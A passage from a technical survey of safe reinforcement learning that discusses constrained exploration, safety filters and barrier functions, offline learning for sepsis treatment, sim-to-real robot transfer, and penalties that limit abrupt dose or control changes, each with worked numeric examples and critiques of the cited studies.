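The proof also requires a very large amount of data. DOPE+ has to use the starting policy until its estimates are good enough for the pessimistic problem to have a solution. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this takes $H^3S^2A/(d-d_b)^2$ trajectories. For the infusion, with a limit of 2 high-dose steps and a starting policy that averages 1, that is 11.7 million patients. Far fewer might be enough in practice, but the proof would not cover that case. In a simulation with three states, DOPE and DOPE+ both avoided violations over 200,000 trajectories, and DOPE+ had less regret.

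### Testing a policy on many plausible models

An engineer who already has a rough model of a robot can start from much better estimates. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use such a model to generate many versions of the robot's dynamics that are consistent with what the engineer knows. A policy may run on the real robot only if it meets a slightly tightened limit in every version:

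$$J_c(\pi, f^m) \le d - \Delta \quad \text{for } m = 1, \dots, M$$

Here $f^m$ is one version of the dynamics and $\Delta$ is a safety margin. Suppose the limit is 8, the margin is 0.5, and a policy's predicted costs in three versions are 5, 7 and 9.5. The average of 7.2 is within the tightened limit of 7.5, but the algorithm rejects the policy because the third version might be the true one. As data from the robot narrow the range of plausible dynamics, the algorithm can accept policies it would have rejected earlier.

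The algorithm also requires each policy to visit situations that the model predicts poorly, so that the total uncertainty reaches a set minimum. If the policy with the best predicted reward already meets this minimum, no extra exploration is necessary. If no safe policy can meet it, the algorithm stops exploring and returns the best policy it has found.

Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy meets the average limit. The proof assumes that the initial model's error has a known bound and at least one policy is safe under all the dynamics within that bound. It also assumes a particular kind of random noise and enough sampled versions to include one close to the truth. The final policy is nearly optimal only among those the algorithm can reach by small changes through other safe policies. If two good ways of driving around an obstacle are separated by policies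 that crash, the algorithm may never discover the second.

The results are good, but the main simulated tests, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a moving cart, used a faster sampling method that the proof doesn't cover. Over five runs per task, this version had no violations and finished with average rewards of −185.5 on the pendulum and −274.8 on the cart, where closer to zero is better. The version that the proof covers also had no violations, and scored −190.3 and −274.8. A third version, which drew new models after each update, broke the limit slightly on the cart task. The planner used fixed penalties to solve the constrained problem, so someone still had to choose the weights.

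The team then trained a small remote-controlled race car that takes 60 commands per second. They began with about seven minutes of driving (25,000 steps) recorded from a safe but suboptimal policy. The car then practised for 75 episodes in each of three runs. The safety cost was the energy lost in collisions with tyres, and the limit allowed minor contact. Checking each policy against five neural-network models kept the cost within the limit throughout and improved the reward. A version that relied on the average prediction had higher costs during training.

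The proof doesn't cover the neural networks, and three runs with a toy car are too few to show how often a rare failure would occur. The method also sends a new policy to the car after every episode, which is easy on a test track but burdensome for a fleet that has to validate each release.

### Correcting an unsafe action

A safety filter sits between the policy and the machine, checks each proposed action, and changes it if necessary. The filter can therefore be used before the policy itself is safe. Kushwaha and colleagues describe such a filter for robot arms, which replaces an excessive torque command with one inside the motor's limits.

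For a limit on position or speed, the filter has to predict where an action will lead. Engineers often use a control barrier function $h(s)$, which is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. An action is acceptable if

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1$$

The machine may therefore use up at most a fraction $\alpha$ of its remaining safety margin in one step. If it starts in the safe region and every action meets the condition, $h$ never becomes negative. When a proposed action breaks the condition, the filter chooses the nearest action that meets it:

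$$a_t = \arg\min_a \lVert a - a_t^{\text{proposed}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h\big(f(s_t,a)\big) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s_t)$$

where $f$ is the model that predicts the next state.

Suppose a gripper is 30 cm from a wall and must stay at least 10 cm away, so $h$ is 20 cm. It takes ten commands per second, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The policy proposes moving towards the wall at 1 metre per second, which would cover 10 cm in one step and leave $h$ at 10 cm. The condition requires $h$ to be at least $0.8 \times 20 = 16$ cm after the step, so the filter reduces the speed to 0.4 metres per second and the gripper moves 4 cm. If the policy proposes the same speed again, the filter allows only 0.32 metres per second, because $h$ must now be at least $0.8 \times 16 = 12.8$ cm after the step.

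A simpler filter that checked only whether the next position was safe would allow full speed for two steps. The gripper would reach the 10 cm boundary at 1 metre per second and have to stop dead. Real machines can't do that, so the barrier must also account for braking distance:

$$h = \text{distance} - d_{\text{safe}} - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

where $v$ is the speed towards the obstacle and $b$ is the strongest braking available. For a car at 15 metres per second that can brake at 8 m/s², the last term is 14 metres. If a wet road reduces its braking to 5 m/s², the car needs 22.5 metres, so a filter that still assumes 8 m/s² will act more than 8 metres too late.

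With an accurate model and a safe starting point, a filter can protect the machine from the first training step onward, even if the policy is random. But it protects only against the dangers its barrier covers, so the wall filter would not stop the gripper from crushing a part. A filter's corrections can also make movements less smooth if the policy keeps proposing unsafe actions.

The training data must record the action that the machine actually took. If the log shows a speed of 1 metre per second when the safety filter allowed only 0.4, the program may learn that full speed near a wall is harmless. Engineers would discover the mistake only when the filter failed or somebody removed it.

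### Mixing a trusted controller with a learned policy

RL-AR (Tian et al., NeurIPS 2024) gradually shifts control from a trusted controller to a learned policy. The trusted controller uses model predictive control (MPC). At each step, it uses an estimated model to plan several actions ahead, rejects plans that would break a limit, and carries out the first action of the best remaining plan. The learned policy is trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy method with no safety limits of its own.

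The executed action is a weighted average of the two:

$$a = \beta(s)\,a_{\text{MPC}} + \big(1-\beta(s)\big)\,a_{\text{learned}}$$

The weight $\beta(s)$ starts close to 1 in every state, so the controller almost entirely determines the action. If the controller recommends 1 unit of insulin and the untrained policy recommends 3, a weight of 0.95 gives 1.1 units. The algorithm then adjusts $\beta$ to maximise the estimated long-term reward. States that the system visits often have more influence on these updates, so the learned policy tends to gain control there first. If $\beta$ later falls to 0.2 in the state from the insulin example and the recommendations haven't changed, the dose becomes 2.6 units.

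Tian and colleagues compared RL-AR with five other methods on four simulated tasks. An episode failed as soon as the system crossed a safety boundary. The table gives the number of failures in the first 100 training episodes, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Glucose, insulin only | Glucose, two hormones | Chemical reactor | Pole on a cart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-AR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MPC alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
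| SAC alone | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |
| Learned correction to MPC | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| CPO | 8.0 | 72.4 | 100 | 21.8 |
| SEditor, a learned safety filter | 6.8 | 74.6 | 97.2 | 17.4 |

The methods in the last two rows are designed for safety, but they had to fail before they could learn to avoid failure. The comparison is slightly unfair to them because RL-AR and MPC had a model from the start, so the team also tested SAC, CPO and SEditor after pretraining them on that model. They then failed less often, but only SEditor avoided failure altogether, and only on the insulin task.

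RL-AR achieved this without giving up performance. Its final score on the insulin task was −1.37, compared with −1.51 for SAC and −4.55 for MPC, where closer to zero is better. On the two-hormone task it scored −3.60, compared with −7.43 for SAC and −7.60 for MPC. SAC scored slightly better than RL-AR only on the cart task.

The safety of RL-AR depends on the quality of the controller's model. On the insulin task, the team reduced two parameters of the simulated patient but left the controller's model unchanged. Episodes failed only when both parameters were about three-eighths or less of the model's values, but in the worst cases all of the first 100 episodes failed. RL-AR thus tolerated large errors in these parameters when the model's equations were right. The test doesn't show what happens when the equations are wrong, as they may well be for a patient with septic shock.

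RL-AR also has weaker safety guarantees than a filter. Its theorems cover reward and convergence to a good policy, but none proves that the mixed action is safe. Averaging two safe actions can be dangerous. If the controller would steer left around an obstacle and the learned policy would steer right, an equal mixture drives straight into it. The controller's protection also fades as $\beta$ falls, whereas a filter can stay in place after training. I would keep a separate filter on any robot that used this method.

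### Why filters suit robots better than patients

A filter that enforces a maximum norepinephrine dose needs no model of the patient. If the policy proposes 0.5 and the maximum is 0.4, the filter lowers the dose to 0.4. A filter that enforces a blood pressure limit does need a model, because it has to predict how the patient will respond to the dose.

Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 58 mmHg and the filter must keep it above 55. Patients respond differently to the same dose, so a filter designed for the typical response could give some patients too little of the drug. A filter designed for the weakest response would give everyone higher doses, including the many who don't need them. Doctors often learn how a patient responds only by giving the drug, whereas engineers can measure a robot's brakes before it moves.

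Filters also need frequent, accurate readings. The gripper's filter can correct a command ten times a second, while the example infusion program acts once every four hours. If the barrier depends on lactate, the filter may be unable to check whether the patient is in the safe region until the next blood sample.

Finally, a filter needs a safe action to fall back on. A robot arm on a bench can usually stop, but stopping an infusion may kill a patient whose blood pressure depends on it, and continuing the same dose can also be wrong. A hospital could instead restrict the program to doses that doctors have often given to similar patients, much as the AI Clinician's developers excluded rare actions. This filter would be only as reliable as the records of past treatment.

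## Learning from records and simulators first

Besides using its records to filter unusual doses, a hospital can use them to train a program on a whole policy before it treats anyone. A robot can do much of its learning in a simulator, and in both cases the worst early policies harm nobody.

### Why medicine starts with records

Yan and colleagues treat testing alternative treatments on patients as strictly prohibited, so a treatment policy usually has to come from offline reinforcement learning, which uses only existing records. Offline learning also keeps the policy switching cost low, because the hospital has to approve and install only the final version, however many times the policy changes during training.

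The danger comes afterwards, when that version prescribes a dose that doctors seldom gave in the same situation.

### Why rare doses look better than they are

Suppose a hospital's charts contain 404 decisions for patients with a blood pressure of 58 mmHg on a norepinephrine dose of 0.1. Doctors raised the dose to 0.2 in 400 cases, and 240 of those patients reached the pressure target. They raised it to 0.4 in the other four cases, and all four patients reached the target. A program that compares the observed success rates, 60% and 100%, will pick 0.4, even if the true rates are 60% for 0.2 and 50% for 0.4.

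At a 50% success rate, four successes in a row happen only one time in 16. But the program makes the same comparison in every state, and if each of 20 states has four such records, the chance that at least one state shows four successes is 72%. Because the program always picks the highest estimate, it tends to pick estimates that are too high by chance.

Q-learning can spread an overestimate from one state to others. Each update uses the best estimate from the next state, so an inflated value there also raises the value of every action that leads to that state. An online program would try the overrated action, see it fail and lower the estimate, but an offline program gets no results from new patients to correct it. If doctors never gave a particular dose, a neural network will still extrapolate a value for it, which may be far too high.

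### Pessimism about thin data

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty. Yin and colleagues give the simplest form, in which the program picks the action with the highest

$$\text{score}(a) = \hat r(a) - \alpha\, u(a)$$

where $\hat r$ is the estimated reward, $u$ is its uncertainty and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Let $u$ be $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a dose with $n$ records, and let $\alpha$ be 1. The dose of 0.2 then scores $0.60 - 0.05 = 0.55$ and the dose of 0.4 scores $1.00 - 0.50 = 0.50$, so the program picks 0.2. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it would pick 0.4 again, so the designer has to choose the penalty carefully. DOPE+ does the opposite and adds a bonus to uncertain rewards, which makes sense only for a program that can try the action and learn from the result.

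Unlike copying doctors, pessimism can select a dose they chose less often. If doctors had given a dose of 0.4 to 100 patients and 75 had reached the target, that dose would score $0.75 - 0.10 = 0.65$ and be selected, even though doctors chose 0.2 four times as often.

Over several steps, the program subtracts a penalty from $Q$ at every step. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Yin and colleagues use

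$$\Gamma_h(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(r + V_{h+1})}{n_{s,a}}} + \frac{H}{n_{s,a}}$$

where the variance measures how much the outcome differs between patients who receive the same dose in the same state. If its square root is 4 steps on target and $H$ is 18, the penalty is 6.5 steps for a dose with four records and about 0.25 steps for one with 400.

Another approach keeps the whole policy close to recorded behaviour. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) gives the usual constrained form:

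$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d \quad \text{and} \quad D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta) \le \epsilon$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is the policy that produced the records, and $D$ measures how far the new policy departs from it. Keeping $D$ small can be stricter than penalizing uncertainty. Suppose doctors gave 1% of 100,000 similar patients a dose of 0.4, with excellent results. Those thousand records leave little uncertainty, so a program that only penalizes uncertainty could give all such patients that dose, while a program that has to stay close to how often doctors gave each dose could not.

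No pessimistic method can find a good treatment that doctors never tried. Yin and colleagues give the example of a mediocre doctor who always uses one treatment for certain patients. Even infinitely many of that doctor's charts might not reveal the best policy. Their error bound therefore includes a term that more data cannot shrink. Suppose the best policy would give 20% of patients a dose at step 10 that no doctor ever gave in that state. The bound has to allow for losing the reward from all nine remaining steps for those patients, which averages to 1.8 steps of reward across all patients.

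A pessimistic program can also reject a good treatment that doctors tried too rarely. If 0.4 actually works 90% of the time, a program that picks 0.2 succeeds 30 percentage points less often. Yin and colleagues note that optimism may do better when good actions are rare in the data, but a hospital cannot know beforehand whether its data are like this.

The penalty doesn't correct for bias in the records either. If doctors gave 0.4 mainly to patients who looked stronger, for reasons nobody wrote down, ten thousand records would only narrow the program's uncertainty around the wrong number.

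### Guarding states as well as doses

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a popular method, lowers the estimated value of actions that are missing from the records. Yan and colleagues object that it ignores unfamiliar states. For example, giving a litre of fluid over four hours may be common in the records, but a policy that does so at each of 18 steps would give the patient 18 litres, a total that few or no records contain.

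Their method, Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning (OGSRL), restricts states and doses together:

1. A guard estimates how densely the records cover each combination of state and dose, and marks the sparsest combinations as unfamiliar. If the designer sets the share at 5%, the guard finds the density that 5% of the recorded combinations fall below.
2. A patient model predicts the next state from what happened to the most similar patients in the records who received similar treatment.
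3. CPO, which checks the limits before each update, trains a policy on these simulated patients.

The training problem has the guard as an extra constraint:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t g(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d_g \quad \text{and} \quad J_{c_j}(\pi) \le d_j$$

where $g$ is 1 for an unfamiliar combination and 0 otherwise, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and the costs $c_j$ cover low oxygen and low urine output. The medical limits address known dangers, while the guard keeps the policy in situations where the patient model is likely to be accurate. The guard works only during training, so it is not a safety filter and does not check doses at the bedside.

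The team used 18,923 intensive care stays from the MIMIC-III database and split them into four-hour steps. The policy set the amount of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose for each step, based on a state with 13 features, including oxygen saturation, urine output, total fluid so far and age. The team trained every method five times and compared the results with doctors' decisions.

| Method | Agreement with doctors | Estimated mortality | Change in vasopressor dose |
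|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | – | 6.32% | 4.34 |
| CQL | 78.9% | 4.86% | 4.18 |
| CQL with guard | 90.9% | 5.53% | 3.13 |
| Patient model, medical limits only | 0.004% | – | 50.5 |
| Patient model, guard only | 57.1% | 2.32% | 1.24 |
| Patient model, guard and medical limits (OGSRL) | 54.9% | 1.38% | 4.34 |

Without the guard, the policy with medical limits almost never agreed with doctors, and its doses changed so sharply that the team could not estimate mortality. One likely reason is that a patient model can predict safe oxygen levels even for doses missing from its data. With the guard, the policy changed vasopressor doses about as much as doctors did. In simulated treatment, it had 49.8% fewer states with low oxygen and 19.6% fewer with low urine output than ordinary care. CQL with the guard improved oxygen even more but made urine output worse, perhaps because urine output responds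 slowly to treatment. Wang and colleagues include a guarded form of CQL in their tests on simulated patients.

The mortality figures are much less convincing. A fall from 6.32% to 1.38% would prevent 49 deaths per 1,000 patients, a remarkable result for a change in fluid and vasopressor doses. But the team estimated mortality with the same kind of patient model that it used for training, so a policy could score well by exploiting the model's errors. The 13 features also leave out blood pressure, which vasopressors are mainly meant to raise and which doctors could see when they chose a dose.

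OGSRL also guarantees that, if the designer tightens the medical limits enough to cover the model's errors, the policy meets the real limits on average and comes close to the best policy that the data support, with probability at least $1 - 2\beta - 4\delta$. Here $\beta$ is the permitted risk of straying into unfamiliar territory, and $\delta$ allows for unlucky data. With $\beta = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the probability is at least 86%.

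In practice, the proof needs far more data than any hospital has. Part of the model's error is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N\,b^{\,2n+m}}}$$

for $N$ records, $n$ features, $m$ treatments and a smoothing width $b$. With 13 features and two treatments, the exponent is 28. If $b$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.01, bringing this expression down to 0.1 takes about 120 billion records, and the study had fewer than 400,000. The experiments also used simpler versions of the guard and the patient model than the proof assumes. Their results are therefore better evidence for OGSRL than the theorem is, even though they come from a single hospital system and no patient has received the treatment.

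### Changing the cost limit after training

OGSRL trains for fixed limits, so a hospital that wanted a stricter limit would have to retrain the policy. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) introduces CAPS, which avoids this retraining. In its simplest form, CAPS trains one policy to maximise reward and another to minimise safety cost. At each step, both policies propose an action. CAPS keeps the actions for which the cost so far plus the predicted future cost stays within the limit, then takes the one with the higher predicted reward. If neither qualifies, it takes the action with the lower predicted cost.

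Suppose the limit is two steps at a high dose and a patient has already had one. The reward policy would give a dose of 0.3, with a predicted 1.4 further high-dose steps, and the cautious policy would give 0.2, with a predicted 0.5. The totals are 2.4 and 1.5, so CAPS gives 0.2. If the hospital raises the limit to three steps, CAPS can give 0.3 without retraining.

The "switching" in its name happens between trained policies within one trajectory. The rule that combines them stays fixed, so this switching adds nothing to the policy switching cost, but the dose may jump whenever control passes from one policy to the other. A new limit changes how the system behaves, so a hospital would probably want to approve the range of limits beforehand.

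Chemingui and colleagues tested CAPS on 38 simulated robot and driving tasks. Its better version kept the average cost within the limit on 34 of them, compared with 19 for the best competing method. With the tightest limits, it succeeded on only 18.

Its guarantee is also more useful for machines than for patients. Even with perfect cost predictions, the expected cost may exceed the limit by $H\epsilon$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $\epsilon$ is the most that chance can change the lowest achievable future cost in one step. For a fully predictable robot, $\epsilon$ is 0. For a patient treated over 18 steps with an $\epsilon$ of 0.5, the expected cost could exceed a limit of 2 steps by 9 steps, which makes the limit meaningless.

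Another approach trains a single policy that takes the desired reward and cost as inputs. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that asking for high reward and low cost can fail if the records contain few trajectories with both. Wachi and colleagues found that the actual cost was above the requested cost on some tasks and below it on others. They therefore adjust the requested reward and cost cautiously on the real system, and prove that each choice is safe with high probability.

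### Training robots in a simulator

A patient model built from charts has the same gaps as the charts, but a robot simulator can predict roughly what happens when the robot does something new. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes training a four-legged robot in 4,096 simultaneous simulations on one graphics card.

No simulator matches the real robot exactly, so engineers use domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's physics during training. At the start of each simulated run, the program picks new values for quantities such as mass, friction and sensor noise, and the policy has to work with all of them. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* varies several quantities by 5% to 20%. At 20%, a 12 kg robot could weigh anything from 9.6 to 14.4 kg. *Humanoid SRL* (2026) delays commands by up to 20 milliseconds. If the real robot falls within these ranges, the policy has already trained on similar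 conditions.

A driving simulator can vary tyre grip in the same way, so the policy learns to leave enough room to stop on a wet road.

A policy trained to maximise average reward over all these variations may do well on average and still crash in the wettest 5%. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes optimising conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead, so that the worst variations count most. This helps when failures are serious, but sacrifices performance needlessly when they are not. *FADA* (2026) warns that training over wide ranges of variation also often makes policies too conservative, much as a person who expects ice everywhere walks slowly on dry ground.

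### What fails on the real machine

Randomisation works poorly when the simulator leaves out an effect. If a real motor responds late and weakens at high speed, varying the simulated masses and friction will not reproduce that. He and Xu cite a 2018 study in which randomised physics alone was not enough for a four-legged robot, and the engineers first had to improve their model of its motors. A year later, another team replaced the motor equations with a neural network trained on real measurements, and the team's policies worked on the robot without further training. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* reports that its team had the same difficulty before adding a learned motor model.

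Contact with the ground and objects is another weak point of simulators. *HuMBLE* (2026) reports that a humanoid's ankles were too stiff when the final policy first ran on the real robot. To address this, the team added random roughness to the simulated ground. Nobody had predicted this fault, so even a well-prepared transfer needs cautious first trials and a safety filter.

Changes in camera images can also make a trained robot fail. In *VLK* (2026), a humanoid walked successfully in 41% of tests after training with fixed lighting and camera positions, 87% after training with only the lighting varied, and 90% after training with both varied. These tests also took place in a simulator, so they measure tolerance of changed images, not success on a real robot.

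SplatSim, a 2025 system that He and Xu review, was tested on real robots. It rebuilds real scenes inside the simulator, so that the images look much like those from the robot's camera. Policies trained this way succeeded in 86.25% of real attempts without any practice on a real robot, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data. The simulator-trained policies failed more than five times as often, which may be acceptable for sorting parcels but not for working beside people.

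A little real practice can close much of the gap between simulation and reality. He and Xu cite a 2019 grasping system that succeeded 70% of the time straight from simulation and 91% after 5,000 real grasps, comparable to a system trained on 580,000 real grasps. A policy can also adjust to the robot by estimating its current mass and friction from its recent movements, which one four-legged robot did within a fraction of a second. The policy itself stays the same, so this adds nothing to the policy switching cost.

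For vehicles, physics may be the easier part to simulate. He and Xu describe a racing drone that beat human world champions after its developers combined simulated training with corrections from real flights. Public roads also contain people, whose behaviour is much harder to randomise. For example, varying tyre grip in simulation would not have prepared Waymo's software for a traffic officer who was briefly hidden from view.

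The published evidence on transfer also calls for some caution. He and Xu graded one main claim from each of 185 papers on reusing robot knowledge, including work on simulators. Most of the comparisons isolated the effect of what was reused, but only 15 also reported how much results varied, and He and Xu found no independent replications.

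## Limiting changes in dose or control

A policy learned from doctors' records may still change doses more abruptly than doctors do. Norepinephrine has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so suddenly lowering the dose can make blood pressure collapse, and suddenly raising it can push blood pressure dangerously high or disturb the heart's rhythm. Intravenous fluid has a half-life of hours, so sudden changes are less dangerous.

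### A sepsis policy with sudden jumps

Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, counted such jumps in a policy learned from intensive care records. They adapted a 2017 method from members of the AI Clinician team that uses a deep Q-network, which replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network. At each step, the policy chose one of five fluid levels and one of five vasopressor levels. The vasopressor levels represented typical doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786, so the largest possible jump was 0.786. Doctors usually consider a dose above 0.5 high.

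The team compared doctors' doses with the policy's recommendations for 2,160 test patients, then changed the training method and compared again.

| Policy | Patients with a jump of 0.786 | Share of patients | Time on vasopressors | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 57 | 2.6% | 15% | 7.16 |
| Learned policy | 756 | 35% | 38% | 10.9 |
| Learned policy, modified | 170 | 7.87% | 24% | 8.07 |

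The first learned policy picked whichever dose had the highest estimated value for the patient's current readings. If giving no drug has a value of 8.1 and giving the top dose has a value of 8.0, a slight change in the readings can reverse the order and change the recommended dose by 0.786. The reward did not penalize these jumps because it covered only organ failure, lactate and survival.

### Did the penalty do anything?

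Jia and colleagues made two changes. They added the latest change in vasopressor dose to the state, so that the network could take the previous dose into account. They also added a penalty to the loss, the error that training tries to minimise:

$$L = \big(Q_{\text{target}} - Q(s,a)\big)^2 + \lambda_1 \max\big(|Q(s,a)| - 20,\, 0\big) + \lambda_2 \max\big(|V_{\text{change}}| - 0.75,\, 0\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary Q-learning error, and the second discourages values beyond ±20. In the third, $V_{\text{change}}$ is the recommended dose minus the previous one.

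This penalty is difficult to train with because the recommended dose is an argmax, the dose with the highest $Q$. Training follows the gradient, so a penalty can affect the network only if it varies with tiny changes in the parameters. For example, a patient might be on no vasopressor, with a $Q$ of 7.2 for the top dose and 7.0 for giving no drug. The third term is then $0.786 - 0.75 = 0.036$, before the weight $\lambda_2$. If training lowers the top dose's $Q$ to 7.1, that dose is still recommended and the penalty is still 0.036. Once its $Q$ falls below 7.0, the penalty drops to zero. The penalty is flat on both sides of the drop, so its gradient there is zero, however large $\lambda_2$ is.

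One solution is to have the program choose between the two doses with probabilities that depend smoothly on their values. Lowering the top dose's value from 7.2 to 7.1 could then reduce its chance of being chosen from 55% to 52.5%, which would also reduce the expected penalty. Another solution is to subtract the penalty from the reward, so that the penalty enters $Q_{\text{target}}$ directly.

So unless the team's code differs from the published equation, something else reduced the jumps. The new state feature may have helped. The modified policy also prescribed vasopressors less often, so there were fewer chances for a jump. Retraining a deep Q-network can also produce a rather different policy by itself. The paper doesn't test the two changes separately.

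The 0.75 threshold also misses some large jumps. A move from 0.04 to 0.786 is a change of 0.746, so it is neither penalized nor counted in the table. A policy could therefore avoid the penalty by giving a dose of 0.04 for one step before raising it to 0.786. The modified policy probably did more than use this workaround, because the team's plot of each patient's largest change shows smaller changes overall.

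The estimated values, however, favored the first policy. It beat the doctors by 3.74 and the modified one by only 0.91, so the safer policy appeared to lose three-quarters of the benefit. Some of that loss may be real. But the team calculated these values with a patient model fitted to the same records, in which only 57 test patients had such a jump, and the reward still did not penalize jumps. A second check, whether mortality was lowest when doctors' doses matched the policy's, supported both policies. A hospital that relied on these two checks would have chosen the first policy, despite its jumps.

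*ICU-Sepsis* (2024), a simulated benchmark built from hospital records, repeats the warning that a policy based only on the current state may change vasopressor doses abruptly.

### Capping each change

The most direct remedy is a hard limit on the size of each change. It needs no penalty weight, and the program can enforce it from the first patient by excluding doses too far from the current one.

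However, the available doses have to suit the limit. With Jia and colleagues' five levels, a cap of 0.3 per step would rule out moves between 0.27 and 0.786, so no patient could reach the top dose from a lower one, and a patient already on it could never leave. Allowing one level per step would permit those moves, but the last step is then a jump of 0.516, while the first is only 0.04. A designer who wants a meaningful cap needs more levels at the high end.

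A cap can also be looser in one direction. For a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing, a designer might allow dose increases of up to 0.3 but decreases of only up to 0.1. But if the pressure overshoots after a large increase, the program can't quickly bring the dose back down.

A cap on dose changes can delay urgent treatment, so it is better to train the policy under the cap than to add the cap afterwards. A policy trained without the cap may learn to wait until blood pressure is dangerously low and then raise the dose in one large jump, which the cap would block. Under the cap, it could learn to start raising the dose earlier.

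A cap on the size of each change doesn't limit the number of changes. A policy that alternates between 0.1 and 0.2 at every step still satisfies a cap of 0.1. To discourage this, the designer has to limit or penalize changes summed over all steps.

### Charging for each change

A switching penalty works only if its size is reasonable relative to the rewards. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) simulated patients with high blood pressure or type 2 diabetes. Each week, the policy chose one of three medication levels and decided whether to contact the patient to encourage them to take the medication. For high blood pressure, one of the study's reward functions gave 1.0 for a first drop of 15 mmHg, 1.5 for a drop of 25 mmHg, and 2.5 for staying below 130 mmHg for four weeks. It subtracted 0.01 for each change of medication.

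With a penalty of 0.01 per change, a policy could change a patient's medication every week for a year and lose 0.51, about half the value of the smallest milestone. A change offsets its penalty if it raises the chance of lasting control by 0.4 percentage points, because $0.004 \times 2.5 = 0.01$. With the study's weekly discount factor of 0.97, the figure is still only 0.9 points when control is six months away. Errors in the estimated values could easily be larger than the penalty, so it would rarely change which action the policy chooses. The penalty is meant to represent the burden on clinicians and patients, but it treats the burden of 100 medication changes as equal to the benefit of getting one more patient to the first milestone.

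The simulation contains a much stronger deterrent to switching, because every change restarts the drug's effect. A drug that eventually lowers pressure by 20 mmHg lowers it by 17 after eight weeks of use, but by only 4 one week after a switch. The policies may therefore have changed medication rarely, but that would be due to how the simulated drugs work. The study's summary of results includes milestone rates and average improvement but not the number of medication changes.

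Too high a penalty can instead keep the policy from starting a useful treatment. If a patient has an even chance of reaching the first milestone and no chance of reaching the others, treatment is worth 0.5 on average. With a penalty of 0.6, the policy would learn never to start it. Singh and colleagues wanted to overcome this kind of inertia in doctors.

A clinic could choose the penalty for each change by deciding how many changes it would accept to bring one more patient under lasting control. If it would accept ten, the penalty should be 0.25. It could instead limit the average number of changes and use a Lagrange multiplier to set the penalty.

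A penalty meant to limit sudden dose changes also has to depend on how the dose changes. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) subtracts a multiple of the vasopressor rate from its sepsis reward. Giving 0.2 for two steps therefore incurs the same total penalty as giving nothing and then 0.4, so the penalty discourages heavy use of the drug but not sudden changes.

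Robot designers often put smoothness into the reward too. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) gives a legged robot with an arm a bonus for each joint that shrinks as the command changes:

$$r_{\text{smooth}} \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{|a_t - a_{t-1}|}{\sigma}\right)$$

If $\sigma$ is 0.1, the robot receives 37% of the bonus for a change of 0.1, 0.7% for a change of 0.5, and almost none for a change of 1. It can therefore still make an emergency movement without a huge penalty. But once a change is large, making it larger barely reduces the bonus, so the bonus does little to prevent the most violent jerks.

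*Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that penalties on action changes can instead increase oscillation when other rewards are sparse.

### Smoothing a robot's policy

A robot policy usually outputs a continuous command, so its designer can put the smoothness term in the policy's own loss and avoid the argmax problem. Ahn and colleagues use

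$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \frac{k}{K}\,\lambda\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mu(s_t) - \mu(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual loss, $\mu(s)$ is the policy's command in state $s$, and $k$ is the number of training steps so far out of $K$. The command varies smoothly with the network's parameters, so this term has a useful gradient. The factor $k/K$ raises its weight from zero to $\lambda$ during training, which lets the policy learn the task before it has to move smoothly.

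The timing can matter a lot. The table shows results for a simulated four-legged robot trained with SAC. A lower oscillation score means smoother commands.

| Smoothing weight | Average return | Oscillation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,656 | 2.29 |
| Half of $\lambda$ throughout | 3,129 | 0.53 |
| Full $\lambda$ throughout | 2,572 | 0.29 |
| Rising from 0 to $\lambda$ | 4,251 | 0.56 |

Using the full weight from the start gave the smoothest motion but reduced the return by 30%. But with PPO on the same robot, the constant full weight did as well as the rising one. A rising weight also leaves the early policies rough, which is hard on a real robot's gears, so it suits training in a simulator much better.

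The smoothness term compares commands only along the path the robot takes, but it also makes the policy less sensitive to sensor noise. If two states often lead to the same next state, the term pulls both of their commands towards the command in that next state, and therefore towards each other. Ahn and colleagues prove that the average squared difference between such commands is at most twice the smoothness term. On a simulated one-legged hopper with heavy sensor noise, the smoothed SAC policy had a return of 1,846, compared with 1,114 without smoothing.

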